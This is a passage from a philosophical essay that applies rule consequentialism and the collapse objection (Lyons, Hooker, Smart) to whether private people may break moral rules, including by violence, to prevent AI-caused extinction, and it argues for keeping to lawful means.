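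The best code would surely confine private people to lawful means, at least where lawful means exist, even though human extinction is plainly a disaster and this rule might seem to permit anything that would prevent it. Billions of people, including the gullible and the angry, have to be able to live safely by the rule. If people felt entitled to use violence whenever they were convinced that the world was in danger, they would attack AI developers, vaccine makers, oil companies and abortion clinics, and hardly any of the attacks would prevent a disaster. The code might well let governments enforce a public ban, since a legislature has to argue in the open and can repeal its mistakes. A rule that let officials secretly decide not to protect a city would do much worse, because nobody could then rely on being protected.

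### Whether the rules would hold

The philosopher David Lyons argued in 1965 that theories that judge acts by the rules with the best results collapse into case-by-case calculation. If a rule such as "never frame an innocent person" also said "unless doing so would have better results", and everyone followed it perfectly, the outcome would always be at least as good as under the original rule. The same is true of every other rule, so the best code seems to contain only the instruction to do whatever has the best results.

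Hooker replies that Lyons imagines people following the rule perfectly, while he judges a rule by what would happen if people accepted it. People who accepted the second rule would miscalculate, favour themselves and lose one another's trust. These effects count against the rule, so the best code contains firmer, simpler rules. This seems a good answer to the collapse objection.

Smart's complaint about rule worship still applies to Hooker, who would follow a rule even in a case where breaking it would clearly be better. Hooker answers that his theory doesn't start from a duty to produce the best outcome. He defends it because it fits our firmest moral convictions and gives an impartial explanation of them. But this means he isn't a consequentialist in the strict sense, since an act can be wrong on his view even though every alternative has a worse outcome. Anyone who uses his rules to justify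 a ban on AI therefore can't claim to justify it by its outcomes alone.

A consequentialist who treats rules only as tools avoids this problem but faces a harder one. She follows a rule only while she expects that to produce better outcomes than breaking it, and the risk of extinction changes that calculation. If a serious wrong committed in good faith has even a 1.8% chance of being the exception that saves humanity, the gain may seem large enough to outweigh the harm from all the wrongs that don't.

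She can answer that the mistakes also affect whether humanity survives. An attack can discredit a ban, a strike can start a war, and a secret betrayal can wreck a treaty. On the figures above, there are about 55 mistakes for every justified exception. Making exceptions therefore raises the total risk of extinction if the average mistake adds more than 1/55 of the risk that a justified exception removes. The size of the future doesn't change this, because it multiplies the harm from mistakes and the benefit of justified exceptions equally. The result depends on how reliable people's judgment is, and nothing suggests that it becomes more reliable when they think the world is about to end.

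People's poor judgment about when to break the rules is a strong reason to keep them, but it is only a reason while their judgment stays poor. If ministers became excellent at judging when framing an innocent engineer would lead to a better outcome, they would no longer have this reason not to frame him.
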